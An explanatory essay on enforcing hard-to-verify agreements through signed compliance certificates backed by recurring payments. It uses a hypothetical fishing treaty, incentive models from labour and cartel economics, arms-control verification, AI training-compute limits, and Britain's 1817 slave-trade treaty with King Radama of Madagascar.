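# Self-certification with conditional payments as a way to enforce agreements that are hard to verify

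## What is self-certification with conditional payment, and why is it used?

Self-certification with conditional payment is a way to enforce an agreement when one side cannot easily check whether the other keeps it. The party that made the promise regularly signs a statement that it has complied, and receives a recurring payment that stops if someone finds it in breach. Governments have used versions of this arrangement for two centuries. Britain tried one against the slave trade in a treaty with King Radama of Madagascar, signed on 23 October 1817, according to the UK Parliament's entry *Treaty with Radama, King of Madagascar*.

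Suppose a small island country and a larger mainland country share a sea. Cod spawn every spring on a bank off the island's coast, and the mainland's fleet depends on the fish that grow up there. The island agrees to keep its boats off the bank from February to May. Each June its fisheries minister signs a one-page statement that no island boat fished there that spring, and each July the mainland pays the island $10 million. If the mainland finds that island boats did fish the bank, the payments end. The spring catch would be worth $4 million to the island, and a healthy stock is worth $30 million a year to the mainland, so both gain from the deal if the island keeps it.

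### The parts of the arrangement

The rule, here the ban on spring fishing, has to be definite enough for a statement about compliance to be true or false. If the two governments never agreed where the bank ends, the minister can certify compliance in good faith after a season that the mainland regards as a continuous breach.

The minister's statement is the certificate. An *attestation* is a signed statement of fact by a named person or organisation, and self-certification is an attestation about one's own compliance. The island, which signs and receives the money, is the *certifying party*. The mainland is the *payer*, though a fund or an international body could also fill that role. Some agreements also require a *countersignature* from someone who does not answer to the certifying party, who could be a mainland consul living in the island's main port.

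The payment recurs, and the mainland owes it only while the island complies. Conservation schemes use a similar arrangement. *What are Payments for Ecosystem Services (PES)?* (2025), a brief from the European Forest Institute, defines such payments as voluntary deals in which the users of a natural service pay its providers on condition that they follow agreed rules. Downstream water users, for example, pay upstream landowners to look after a watershed. Such a scheme doesn't need certificates if the buyer can check compliance by walking through the forest.

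The next step is the finding of breach, a judgement, based on some evidence, that island boats did fish. Whoever makes it can miss a real breach or raise a *false alarm*, a finding against a party that complied. An island that cheats is unlikely to admit it in the certificate, so the finding normally has to start from an *independent signal*, meaning evidence that the certifying party does not control, such as a patrol boat's log or a deckhand's account.

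Even after finding a violation, the mainland still has to stop paying, and it may not want to. It may need the island's vote at a conference, or it may think that a ban that is sometimes broken is better than none. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wrote about this gap between detecting a violation and acting on it. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection is unlikely to deter anyone who does not also expect the consequences to outweigh the gain. In an article the following year, which Roberts (2001) discusses in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Iklé warned that the injured party might let a violation pass to protect long-term policies that it valued more.

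Iklé also distinguished responses that restore the situation as it would have been without an agreement from responses that punish. He expected little from restoration, because a would-be violator can reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". Ending a conditional payment is close to restoration. An island that the mainland catches cheating in its fifth year keeps both the fish and the money from the first four years. It loses only future payments, so the threat of ending them deters the island only if it expects them to continue and cares about them.

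### What "hard to verify" can mean

*Verification* is any means by which one party gains justified confidence that another is complying, beyond taking its word. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, cites a somewhat narrower definition from a UN panel of government experts, in which verification means collecting and analyzing information to judge whether a party is meeting its obligations. A certificate alone is not verification under either definition, because it is only the party's word.

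Verification can fail for different reasons. The simplest is that outsiders cannot see the act, or cannot tell it from something innocent. The island's boats may fish at night without lights. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the same problem on a larger scale with nuclear testing. In early 1963 seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a comprehensive test ban seemed to need inspectors on the ground. Nikita Khrushchev proposed three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The treaty the two sides signed later that year left out underground tests. Biological weapons are even harder to identify because, in Daley's example, the same fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent.

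Sometimes it is clear that a rule was broken, but nobody can show who was responsible. The mainland's scientists might find the spawning stock badly depleted in waters where boats from three countries fish. Or a patrol might photograph an island boat on the bank, and the minister might answer that the captain went there against orders. The evidence of fishing is excellent in both cases. But the payment depends on the recipient's conduct, so the mainland has no clear ground for stopping it unless it can show that the recipient is to blame.

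A party may refuse inspection for reasons other than hiding a violation. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. In their account, Saddam Hussein's government did this rather than cooperate because it believed the United States would use whatever the inspectors learned to help organise its overthrow, and not because it had weapons to protect.

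That case overlaps with the last kind of difficulty, in which an inspection would show whether a party had complied but would also expose other secrets. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off, and they think it explains much of why states so rarely agree to limit arms. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that comprehensive limits would have needed, for fear of revealing weaknesses in its forces. France insisted on inspections because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained militarily inferior. The most successful agreement of the period covered only the building of capital ships, which governments could count reliably through espionage.

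The severity of the trade-off depends on what else is near what inspectors need to see. Coe and Vaynman compare two possible nuclear bans. Inspectors checking a ban on producing fissile material would visit reactors and enrichment plants, which are large, few and slow. Inspectors checking a ban on turning existing material into warheads might have to search many military bases for a small activity that a state could pass off as conventional explosives testing.

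These differences affect how much money can help. Paying for more patrols helps against night fishing but does little to establish whether a captain had orders. A payment might persuade a government to admit inspectors if it objects because of expense or pride, but it is hard to imagine any payment doing so if the government expects the inspectors to help bring it down.

### How it differs from inspection, fines, bonds and compensation

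Inspection produces evidence, and a conditional payment gives the certifying party something to lose if the evidence goes against it. Many agreements use both. Coe and Vaynman distinguish an "open deal", in which the monitored state cooperates by admitting inspectors or reporting information, from a "closed deal", in which the other side relies on what it can learn without cooperation, through spies, intercepted messages and overhead imagery. A certificate backed by a payment but no inspection is technically a little open, since the party reports something. In practice it is much more like a closed deal, because the payer learns little from a statement that an honest party and a cheat would both sign.

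A government can fine a company in its own territory, but the mainland has no power to collect a fine from the island. It can, however, withhold the next $10 million without a court or a navy. This is a large part of the arrangement's appeal between sovereign states. The other part is that it requires very little of the party that signs, which does not have to open its ports or put up any money.

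Unlike a conditional payment, a *bond* requires the certifying party to deposit money in advance, which it forfeits on breach. Economists have studied the choice between the two mostly in the workplace, where the agreement is an employment contract and the breach is shirking or theft. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) showed that in the simplest model, a firm free to demand any bond it liked would spend nothing on monitoring its workers. It would pay them no more than they could earn elsewhere and rely on the size of the bond to deter breach. Real firms rarely ask for bonds, and they spend heavily on supervision. If something limits the bond, the firm in the model can either monitor more closely or pay a premium wage that workers would not want to lose. A conditional payment between states works like that premium wage.

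Lack of cash is one reason not to demand bonds instead, though Dickens and colleagues doubted that it explains much, since most workers could post something. Another is that whoever holds the bond has a motive to declare a breach and keep the money. Promising the forfeited money to a charity doesn't solve this, because the holder can still threaten forfeiture to extract some other concession. Someone who pays a yearly sum also has a motive to declare a false breach, but a weaker one. The mainland would save $10 million by falsely accusing the island, but the island would then have no reason to stay off the bank, and the mainland values the fish at three times that amount.

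A *clawback* is the right to recover payments already made if a breach is discovered later. It makes evidence of old breaches useful. If the mainland discovers in the eighth year that the island cheated from the start, the island could lose the previous seven years of payments as well as the next one. But the island has probably spent the money, so the mainland would need the same kind of power to recover it that it would need to collect a fine.

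One-off compensation is a single payment to a party for what it gives up. The mainland might pay the island $60 million at the outset and trust it to stay off the bank, but the mainland would then have nothing left to withhold if the island broke the agreement. A single payment makes more sense for acts that are difficult to reverse, such as buying the island's trawlers and scrapping them, because the mainland can watch the scrapping and does not depend on the island's good behaviour every spring afterwards.

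### The central puzzle

If the mainland had no patrols, scientists or talkative deckhand, nobody could check the certificate. An honest island and a cheating one would both sign it and receive $10 million, but the cheating island would also sell $4 million of cod. If the mainland doubled the payment, the honest island would receive $20 million and the cheating one would have $24 million. Cheating would bring in $4 million more however large the payment is, because the island receives the payment either way.

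The payment can therefore deter the island from cheating only through the chance of being found out. The *detection probability* is the chance in a given year that someone discovers a breach and the payer stops paying because of it. If patrols catch the island in one cheating year out of five, and the mainland acts on half of the reports it receives, the detection probability is one in ten. The probability needed to deter cheating depends on the size of the payment and of the temptation to cheat.

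Coe and Vaynman build the same point into their model of arms control. One state rewards another for not arming, and can withdraw the reward only if it catches the other cheating. In each period, the secret effort to arm succeeds with probability λ, and the new weapon then reveals the cheating. If the effort has not yet succeeded, the monitoring state still detects it with probability τ. The threat of withdrawal is therefore weighted by λ + τ(1 − λ), which is 0.28 if λ is 0.1 and τ is 0.2.

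Many breaches never become apparent the way a new weapon does. Cod caught in breach of an agreement, for example, leaves no trace once someone has eaten it. In such cases the λ term disappears and the threat depends on τ alone, so if τ is also zero, there is no threat. Bonds have the same limitation. Dickens and colleagues reasonably assumed that a shirking worker runs some risk of discovery even when the firm spends nothing on monitoring, because ordinary management uncovers some shirking. Without that risk, no bond would be large enough to deter shirking.

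The chance of losing the payment must also be higher for a party that cheats than for one that complies. If the mainland cut off the money as often after honest seasons as after dishonest ones, the island would gain nothing by being honest, however often the mainland acted. Coe and Vaynman set this condition aside by assuming that their monitoring state never sees a breach that did not happen.

### Why the question arises for AI training

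Restrictions on training AI models raise the same problem. A *training restriction* is a rule on how developers may train a model, for example by limiting computing power, data or method. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Article IV of one draft treaty would let countries conduct training runs below 10²² FLOP without oversight, while runs above 10²⁴ could go ahead under special exceptions from an international agency. Much of the evidence about whether a developer kept to such a limit is held by the developer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers know what data they used and what safety problems arose in development, but they don't disclose much of this. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found that training data and training compute were among the subjects on which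 companies disclosed least. Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that regulators cannot reliably determine for themselves what systems a company uses internally. Training restrictions, too, can be hard to verify in different ways. Daley treats a clandestine computing cluster as a problem of detection and a run spread across several firms or countries as one of attribution. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, ask how anyone would decide whether to blame a cloud provider or its customer. Some proposals already include self-certification. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests that several employees from different divisions of a developer periodically sign a statement that no forbidden research is active or planned. He considers this cheap but ineffective against a highly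 competent adversary, and he attaches no payment to the signatures.

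## When does the threat of losing a payment make compliance worthwhile?

The island in the cod example will keep its boats off the bank if it earns more from honesty than from cheating. That depends on four quantities: the yearly payment P ($10 million), the yearly gain from breach G (the $4 million of spring cod), the detection probability q, and the discount factor d, which measures patience. An island with d = 0.9 values a dollar next year at 90 cents today. It values $1 a year forever, starting today, at $10, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

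A few assumptions keep the first calculation simple. The mainland never accuses an honest island. A finding of breach ends all future payments but comes too late to stop the payment for the year of the breach. The island cares only about money and does not mind risk.

### A breach that can continue after the payments stop

Suppose the island considers cheating for one season. It gains G immediately. With probability q the mainland finds out, and from the next year on the island loses P every year. But it then has no reason to stay off the bank, so it fishes openly and earns G every year. Its net loss is P − G a year, starting next year, which is worth d(P − G)/(1 − d) today. Cheating does not pay if the gain is no larger than this loss multiplied by the chance of suffering it:

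G ≤ q × d(P − G)/(1 − d)

Solving for P gives the payment that makes compliance worthwhile:

P ≥ G(1 + (1 − d)/(dq))

An island that means to cheat every year faces the same threshold, because it meets the same choice again each spring.

With d = 0.9 and certain detection, the payment has to be at least 1.11G, or $4.4 million. If the mainland catches and punishes one cheating year in ten (q = 0.1), the minimum rises to 2.11G, or $8.4 million, so the $10 million in the example is enough. At one year in a hundred, the minimum is 12.1G, or $48.4 million, which the mainland would never pay because a healthy stock is worth only $30 million a year to it. The $10 million payment is too small once q falls below about 7.4%. Below about 1.7%, no payment the mainland would be willing to make is large enough.

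The required payment has two parts. The first, G, replaces the fish the island gives up. The second, G(1 − d)/(dq), is a premium that gives the island a reason not to risk losing the payment. Only the premium depends on detection, and halving q doubles it. Impatience also raises it steeply. A ruler who expects a coup might have a discount factor of 0.5, which would raise the premium at q = 0.1 from 1.11G to 10G.

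Economists first worked out this condition for wages. In *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) modelled workers who dislike effort and employers who catch shirkers only some of the time, at rate q. To prevent shirking, the wage must cover the unemployment benefit, the cost of effort e, and a premium of e(a + b + r)/q, where r is the interest rate, b is the rate at which workers lose their jobs for reasons unrelated to shirking, and a is the rate at which unemployed workers find new ones. If a, b and the benefit are all zero, the wage must be at least e + er/q. This is the island's condition, with e in place of G and r in place of (1 − d)/d.

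Shapiro and Stiglitz used the model to prove that imperfect monitoring and full employment cannot coexist in equilibrium. If workers could immediately get an equally good job after being fired, they would lose nothing by being fired, and everyone would shirk. The same reasoning applies to an island that could sign a similar deal with another country the following week and, more weakly, to one that expects the mainland to relent after a year or two.

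### When detection also ends the breach

Now suppose that the island can sell spring cod only in the mainland's ports, and that customs officers will turn the fish away once they know where it comes from. A finding of breach then ends the fishing as well as the payments. Compared with an honest island, one that gets caught loses the whole of P each year, and no open fishing softens the blow. Cheating does not pay if G ≤ q × dP/(1 − d), which gives:

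P ≥ G(1 − d)/(dq)

With d = 0.9, the two conditions require these payments:

| Detection probability | If the breach can continue | If detection ends the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11G ($4.4 million) | 0.11G ($0.4 million) |
| 0.1 | 2.11G ($8.4 million) | 1.11G ($4.4 million) |
| 0.01 | 12.1G ($48.4 million) | 11.1G ($44.4 million) |

The difference is exactly G in every row. An island that can keep fishing after the payments stop still gets G a year from it, so it loses out only if the annual payment is more than G. If detection ends the fishing, the payment only has to cover the premium.

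The smaller figures are a little misleading because they apply only to parties that could not have committed the breach openly even before signing, or that had to sign for some other reason. A payment of $0.4 million might keep the island honest once it has signed, but an island that was free to sell $4 million of spring cod would not sign for so little.

Both conditions imply that money matters most when the chance of detection is neither very low nor very high. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), in *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption*, found this pattern in the public hospitals of Buenos Aires in 1996–97, using the prices hospitals paid for basic, identical supplies as a sign of corruption. Prices fell by 15% in the first nine months of a crackdown, and while auditing was most intense, better-paid officials got no lower prices than others. Later, when auditing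 was at an intermediate level, prices rose again but stayed 10% below their old level, and hospitals that paid higher wages did get lower prices. This is decent evidence that pay and detection work together, but it comes from individual officials, and governments may respond differently.

So far q has been fixed, but it may depend on how many others cheat, particularly if the evidence comes from other parties. *Corruption Lecture* (Olken, 2017) considers officials who lose both job and bribe if caught. If the probability of being caught is p, keeping them honest requires a wage premium of at least (1 − p)/p times the bribe. Suppose a share c of officials is corrupt and p = 1 − c. A premium equal to the bribe then keeps officials honest when fewer than half are corrupt, but fails when more than half are. The same pay can therefore support either widespread honesty or widespread corruption,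 so a temporary crackdown can have permanent effects.

### False alarms

Suppose the mainland wrongly finds a breach in a fraction f of honest years. This weakens the incentive in two ways. Cheating raises the chance of losing the payment only from f to q, so only the difference counts. The payment is also worth less to an honest island, which expects to lose it sooner or later. Its value falls from P/(1 − d) to P/(1 − d + df). When a finding also ends the breach, the condition becomes:

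P ≥ G(1 − d + df)/(d(q − f))

With d = 0.9, q = 0.1 and f = 0.02, the payment must be about 1.64G, compared with 1.11G without false alarms. The smaller gap between q and f raises it to 1.39G, and the agreement's shorter expected life raises it to 1.64G. If f is 0.05, the payment must be 3.22G, and if f equals q, no payment is enough.

An island that can keep fishing still needs the extra G, which brings the required payment to 2.64G, or about $10.6 million. A false-alarm rate of just 2% is therefore enough to make the $10 million payment too small.

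Accepting weaker evidence helps the mainland catch more cheating, but it can also increase the payment needed to make compliance worthwhile. Suppose a laxer standard raises the chance of detecting cheating each year, q, from 0.1 to 0.3, and the chance of wrongly finding that an honest island cheated, f, from 0.02 to 0.15. The required payment rises slightly, from 1.64G to 1.74G, and an honest island can expect to lose its income within about seven years.

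Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied punishment under this kind of uncertainty. In their model, the members of a cartel agree to restrict output to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, so it can't tell whether a low price was caused by cheating or weak demand. The firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they all produce what they would without a cartel for a fixed period, then resume cooperation.

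Green and Porter showed that such an arrangement can sustain itself if the extra profit from slightly overproducing exactly balances the added risk of setting off a price war. In equilibrium no firm cheats, so every firm knows that a low price came from weak demand. They start a price war anyway, because otherwise cheating would become profitable between price wars. In one of their examples, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in a normal week, so a ten-week price war breaks out about once a year. Those numbers are close to Porter's estimates for an American rail-freight cartel in the 1880s.

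If the evidence is noisy and the payment is just large enough to keep the island honest, most findings of breach may well be mistaken, and the mainland has to act on them anyway. But the mainland can cut off one recipient and keep paying the others, which is an advantage over the cartel, whose members could not single out a suspect and had to punish everyone at once.

A temporary suspension is kinder to an honest party, but it requires a larger yearly payment. If payments stop for five years and then resume, and the breach is impossible in the meantime, the required payment at q = 0.1 rises from 1.11G to 2.71G. With false alarms at 2%, it is 3.64G. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986) proved in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* that the best symmetric arrangements in the Green–Porter model need only two levels of output. Pearce explained in 1992 (reproduced in yyasuda,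 2010, *green porter model and aps1986*) that milder punishments triggered by a wider range of prices are generally less efficient because the wider range is worse at separating good behaviour from bad. This suggests that severe penalties on strong evidence would serve a payer better than mild penalties on weak evidence.

A counterargument, which Dickens and colleagues credit to George Stigler, is that if a small infraction carries the same penalty as a large one, someone who has decided to break the rules may as well commit the large one. For example, an island that loses its whole payment for one boat on the bank has no reason to limit itself to one.

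### A single irreversible breach

Some promises can be broken only once. Suppose a government receives a yearly payment to keep a weapon design secret. It could sell a copy for L, and the buyer could never unlearn it. The government gains L immediately and risks losing the payments from the next year on. It has nothing further to gain once the payments stop, so the condition has the same form as when detection ends the breach:

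P ≥ L(1 − d)/(dq)

The government can gain L only once, but the payer must pay P every year. With d = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the yearly payment has to be 1.11L. If the design would sell for $60 million, the payer must offer about $67 million every year, which is more than the government could make from the sale. If detection were certain, $6.7 million a year would be enough.

This assumes that the payer has only one chance to discover the sale. Old breaches often leave evidence, such as the buyer's weapon, a bank record or a retired official who might talk. If an undiscovered sale also has a 10% chance of coming to light in each later year, the required payment drops from 1.11L to 0.21L, or $12.7 million. If the yearly chance is 1%, it drops from 11.1L to 1.21L. Preserving evidence and protecting witnesses may therefore deter an irreversible breach more than a large increase in the payment would.

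Two weaknesses remain. The condition depends on what the breach is worth to the party that commits it, but the harm to the payer could be many times larger, and stopping the payments afterwards does not undo it. The value of the breach can also rise. A payment that deterred a $60 million sale will fail if a new buyer offers $200 million, and the payer might not hear about the offer.

### Bonds, hostages and delayed payment

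If the island can fish openly after a violation is detected, it must stand to lose something worth G/(dq) on top of the $4 million a year that replaces its catch. At q = 0.1, this is $44.4 million, which is what an extra $4.4 million a year forever is worth to the island. The mainland could pay that premium, bringing the yearly payment to $8.4 million. If the island instead deposited a $44.4 million bond, the mainland would only need to pay the $4 million.

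*Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) first made this argument about officials who might take bribes. One of its remedies was to pay enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere, monitor them, and dismiss those caught. Becker and Stigler worked backwards from the second of two periods to find the wages that would deter bribery. The second-period wage has to deter bribery by itself, but in the first period officials also risk losing the extra pay they would receive later. The paper also showed that the government could recover the cost of the higher wages by charging officials an entrance fee, which they earn back through the extra pay as long as they keep the job.

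A bond has to be largest when detection is weakest. At q = 0.01 the island would need to deposit $444 million to protect a $4 million catch. Shapiro and Stiglitz noted that borrowing the deposit doesn't solve this problem if the borrower can go bankrupt, because then the lender's money is at risk. A heavily indebted government is in much the same position as such a borrower.

False alarms add to the cost. At f = 0.02, the island's bond has to rise to about $56 million, and an honest island would expect to lose about $1 million a year through mistaken findings. It would want compensation for this loss, and more if it disliked risk. Dickens and colleagues doubted that the cost of false alarms explains why firms spend so much on monitoring instead of demanding bonds, partly because workers object strenuously to more accurate computer monitoring.

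A bond can be something other than cash. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), which builds on a 1983 article, Williamson analysed the commercial equivalent of exchanging hostages. In his model, a supplier can make a product more cheaply by investing in specialised equipment, but loses that investment if the buyer cancels. Without protection, the supplier has to charge a higher price to cover this risk, and the buyer then cancels some orders that are worth more than the remaining cost of filling them. The buyer can instead post a hostage, something of value that passes to the supplier on cancellation. Williamson showed that if the hostage is worth as much as the lost investment to both of them, the buyer places an order exactly when the product is worth more than the remaining cost of making it.

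Hostages can also bind the payer. The mainland could deposit several years of payments with a bank in a third country to help persuade the island that the money will keep coming.

Another way to create a bond is to hold back part of what the recipient has already earned. Shapiro and Stiglitz pointed out that wages that rise with seniority do this, but carry the same danger as a bond because the employer is tempted to dismiss workers just before the high pay begins. Employers' concern for their reputation restrains them only partly, since outsiders cannot tell a fair dismissal from an unfair one.

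Even if the payer is perfectly honest, delayed payment is a weak deterrent at first. Akerlof and Katz (1986), in *Do Deferred Wages Dominate Involuntary Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device?*, described unpaid wages as a trust fund that workers forfeit if caught shirking. The fund is nearly empty at the start of a career and deters shirking only once it has grown. Suppose the mainland pays the island only the $4 million that replaces the fish and puts all of it into such a fund, with enough interest to offset the island's impatience. At q = 0.1, the fund is too small to deter cheating for the first seven years. Akerlof and Katz found that in a range of cases it is cheaper for the employer to pay a premium than to tolerate early shirking. They also found that monitoring should be intensive at first and can ease off as the fund grows, which seems sensible for a new agreement too.

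A clawback covering the previous five payments would reduce the payment needed at q = 0.1 from $8.4 million to about $5.6 million, ignoring interest. As with the trust fund, the full effect comes only after several years of payments. If the island expects to leave the clawback bill unpaid, the payment needed goes back to $8.4 million.

### The last years of an agreement

Everything above assumes that the payments could go on forever. If the agreement has a known final year, the island cheats in that year because it has no later payment to lose.

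A fixed end date can undermine compliance many years earlier. Suppose the island receives its $10 million payment each year, with q = 0.1 and d = 0.9, and the mainland keeps paying until the end unless it finds a breach. With one year left after the current one, detection costs the island a single $10 million payment, worth $9 million today. A one-in-ten chance of losing that is an expected loss of $0.9 million, which is less than the $4 million the island gains from fishing. Repeating the calculation year by year shows that the island cheats in each of the last nine years. Under a twenty-year agreement, it would comply for eleven years and then start fishing.

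The island would start cheating even earlier if it did not expect to cheat later. In those final years it collects both the fish and the payment until it is detected, and getting caught too soon would put that gain at risk. An island that has complied for eleven years may therefore just be waiting to cheat. Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2014), in *Corruption Dynamics*, observe that research on official corruption has emphasised future legitimate rewards more than expectations of illicit ones.

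A mainland that foresaw this would not pay for the last nine years. The agreement would then effectively end after the eleventh year, and the island would start cheating before that. Williamson discusses the economist Lester Telser's idea of a self-enforcing agreement, in which the only remedy for a violation is to end the relationship. Telser concluded that any finite series of such transactions unravels in this way, so the final date has to be uncertain.

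A large final payment is another solution. It works like a pension that an official forfeits if caught taking bribes. Niehaus and Sukhtankar mention such a pension alongside the wage premium in their summary of Becker and Stigler's argument. To keep the island honest in the last season, the mainland would have to promise to pay it at least $44.4 million one year later if no breach came to light. The island would have to believe that the mainland would pay once it had nothing more to gain from the island's cooperation.

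### A payer who may default or look away

If there is a one-in-ten chance each year that the mainland's parliament will cancel the payments whatever the island does, the island discounts future payments more heavily, and its effective discount factor drops from 0.9 to 0.81. The required payment at q = 0.1 then rises from $8.4 million to about $13.4 million. An unreliable payer therefore has to offer more, and the larger payment may make its parliament more inclined to cancel.

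The island also has to believe that the payments will continue if it complies. If it thinks the mainland will find a pretext to stop paying anyway, it may as well fish. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, a study of threats between states, argues that scholars have concentrated on whether threats are credible and neglected whether the target can trust that it won't be punished if it complies. In the study's account, the credibility of that assurance depends on the coercer's power and its reputation for restraint.

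The opposite danger, which Iklé warned of, is that the mainland lets a breach pass. While the agreement works, the mainland gains $20 million a year after paying the island. If it catches the island cheating but thinks the island will comply from now on, ending the agreement would cost the mainland $20 million a year and bring it nothing. The mainland is therefore tempted to accept an apology, and an island that anticipates this will be less afraid of being caught.

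In the example, patrols catch one cheating year in five and the mainland acts on half of their reports, so q = 0.1. If the mainland acted on every report, the required payment would fall from $8.4 million to $6.2 million. If it acted on only one in ten, the payment would rise to $26.2 million. In Green and Porter's cartel, firms carry out punishments because they all understand that skipping one would destroy the incentive to cooperate. A payer with a single recipient may find it harder to be so strict. It would have more reason to act if other recipients were watching, or it could give the decision to a body that does not share its interest in preserving the agreement.

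### Recipients who exaggerate what they give up

The island knows better than the mainland what its spring catch is worth. It has an incentive to exaggerate, because each extra $1 million that the mainland believes the island is giving up adds $2.1 million to the required payment at q = 0.1 and $12.1 million at q = 0.01. The island could also raise the catch's true value by buying more trawlers before negotiations begin.

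Suppose the mainland deals with many similar islands, and protecting each one's bank is worth $30 million a year. Half of the islands would gain $4 million a year from fishing and half would gain $8 million, but the mainland cannot tell them apart. Keeping all of them honest at q = 0.1 requires paying each island $16.9 million, twice what the $4 million islands need. The mainland's net gain is about $13.1 million per island.

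The mainland could offer $8.4 million instead. In an ordinary purchase, sellers with higher costs would refuse the low price, and the buyer would lose only their business. With self-certification, the islands that gain $8 million from fishing have no reason to refuse. They accept the money and cheat for an average of ten years before the mainland catches them and stops paying. Until then, the mainland keeps an average of only $6.6 million per island with the low offer, about half of what it would keep by paying every island the higher amount.

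## How did Britain's certificate treaty with Madagascar work, and why did it end?

In 1810 British forces captured the French island of Mauritius, whose planters relied on slaves from Madagascar. Many came from Imerina, a small kingdom in Madagascar's central highlands, where Radama I became king that same year. Britain had banned the slave trade in 1807, so Robert Farquhar, the first British governor of Mauritius, had to stop a trade that his own colony depended on. He tried to do this by paying Radama to stop selling slaves. They reached an agreement in October 1817, but Farquhar's stand-in refused to honour it a few months later. Farquhar revived it in 1820, and Radama abandoned it around 1826.

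### What each side wanted

Besides ending slave exports, Farquhar wanted to draw Madagascar into Britain's informal empire through alliances, settlers and missionaries, according to the historian Gwyn Campbell (2022) in *The Context*. Mauritius needed Malagasy food and labour, and Farquhar wanted to keep France out. His attempts to settle the coast went badly. At Port Louquez in the north-east, a young officer struck a chief who had complained about not receiving a customary gift of blue cloth, and the chief's subjects massacred the colonists. Malaria was a bigger problem, killing 27 of the 32 members of one mission to Imerina within six months. The highlands themselves were free of malaria, so an ally there looked safer than a colony on the coast.

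Radama had good reasons to refuse. According to Campbell's *The Adoption of Autarky in Imperial Madagascar, 1820–1835* (1987), slaves were Imerina's only export, and buyers paid for them almost entirely in cash. The trade financed Radama's court and wars, and it was the main source of income for the nobles on his council. But Radama thought those nobles were too powerful. A ban would make them poorer, and if Britain compensated only the king, he would become more powerful relative to them.

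Radama also wanted a port. In June 1817 he marched about 30,000 men to Tamatave, the main harbour on the east coast, and its ruler, Jean René, accepted him as overlord in July. Only the arrival of a British warship stopped Radama from annexing the town. Farquhar was impressed, and offered to recognise Radama as king of all Madagascar and give him military help to bring the whole island under his rule.

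### The certificate and the payment

A British naval lieutenant, Thomas Pye, signed the treaty at Tamatave on 23 October 1817. Lewis Hertslet, the Foreign Office librarian, printed it in *A Complete Collection of the Treaties and Conventions at Present Subsisting* (1820). Radama promised to end the sale of slaves for removal from the island. In return, Britain owed him a yearly package, which the British called the Equivalent:

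- 1,000 dollars in gold and 1,000 dollars in silver
- 100 barrels of gunpowder, each holding 100 pounds
- 100 English muskets with accoutrements, and a supply of flints
- uniforms for 400 soldiers, and 12 sergeants' swords
- 400 pieces of white cloth and 200 of blue
- a full-dress uniform for Radama, and two horses

Some accounts give a single sum instead. King's Collections' *Historical context*, for example, describes the 1820 agreement as an annual payment of 20,000 dollars. Only 2,000 dollars of the package was in coin, so the 20,000 is probably an estimate of the whole package's value. If so, Radama received nine-tenths of his compensation in goods, most of them military.

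Britain owed the Equivalent once it received a certificate that Radama had enforced his laws and proclamations against the trade during the previous quarter. Radama signed the certificate, and the British agent living at his court countersigned it.

The certificate stated that Radama had enforced the ban, not that no slaves had left. If a chief on a distant coast shipped 200 slaves, Radama could still truthfully certify enforcement, provided he had done what he could to stop such sales. This requirement was sensible for a king who did not control most of the coast, and an agent at court could judge the king's efforts better than he could count departures. But Britain might pay in full while exports continued.

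The timing was also a little odd, because the certificate covered three months but the treaty fixed the payment by the year. A short reporting period could have let Britain stop paying soon after a breach, although the two horses and dress uniform would have been hard to split into quarterly instalments.

On the day of the treaty, Radama announced the ban in a proclamation, which Copland's *A History of the Island of Madagascar* (1822) reprints. Anyone who sold a person for export would become a slave, and the king would take their property. Radama directed Jean René and the other coastal chiefs to seize any slaves that dealers tried to export, and to keep them "for their own use and profit". He also gave up his tax on export sales.

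These rules gave the enforcers a financial reason to act, which was useful in places that no royal official could watch. The people whom the chiefs seized remained enslaved under new owners. The ban applied only to taking people off the island, and Radama told his subjects to put their slaves to work planting rice, tending herds and making cloth.

### What the agent could see

The agent was James Hastie, an Irish army sergeant who had tutored two princes of the Merina, the people of Imerina, on Mauritius. From the capital, Antananarivo, he could observe whether Radama issued orders against the trade and punished offenders. He might also notice large convoys leaving for the east coast. When Hastie and the missionary David Jones travelled up from Tamatave in September 1820, before the renewal of the treaty, they passed about 1,000 slaves on their way to the sea, many of them children. Traffic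 on that scale would have been hard to hide from anyone who used the road.

But the same journey took Hastie and Jones seventeen days, so an agent in the capital could not see what René's officials loaded onto ships at Tamatave. If he saw a column of captives, he could not be sure they were being taken for export, because slavery was still legal within Madagascar and they might have been going to a Merina rice field.

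He could not observe the other coasts at all. Campbell (1998) points out in *Imperial Rivalry in the Western Indian Ocean and Schemes in Colonised Madagascar* that Madagascar has nearly 10,000 kilometres of coastline and that Radama had no ports at the beginning of 1817. The Sakalava kingdom of Boina held the north-west, where Muslim merchants called the Antalaotra handled foreign trade. From 1818 French forces occupied the island of Nosy Boraha and nearby Tintingue on the east coast, as well as Fort Dauphin in the south-east. Even Tamatave was only loosely under Radama's authority. A French painter who met René in 1825 wrote that he enjoyed the company of the French, needed the English, and both feared and hated Radama.

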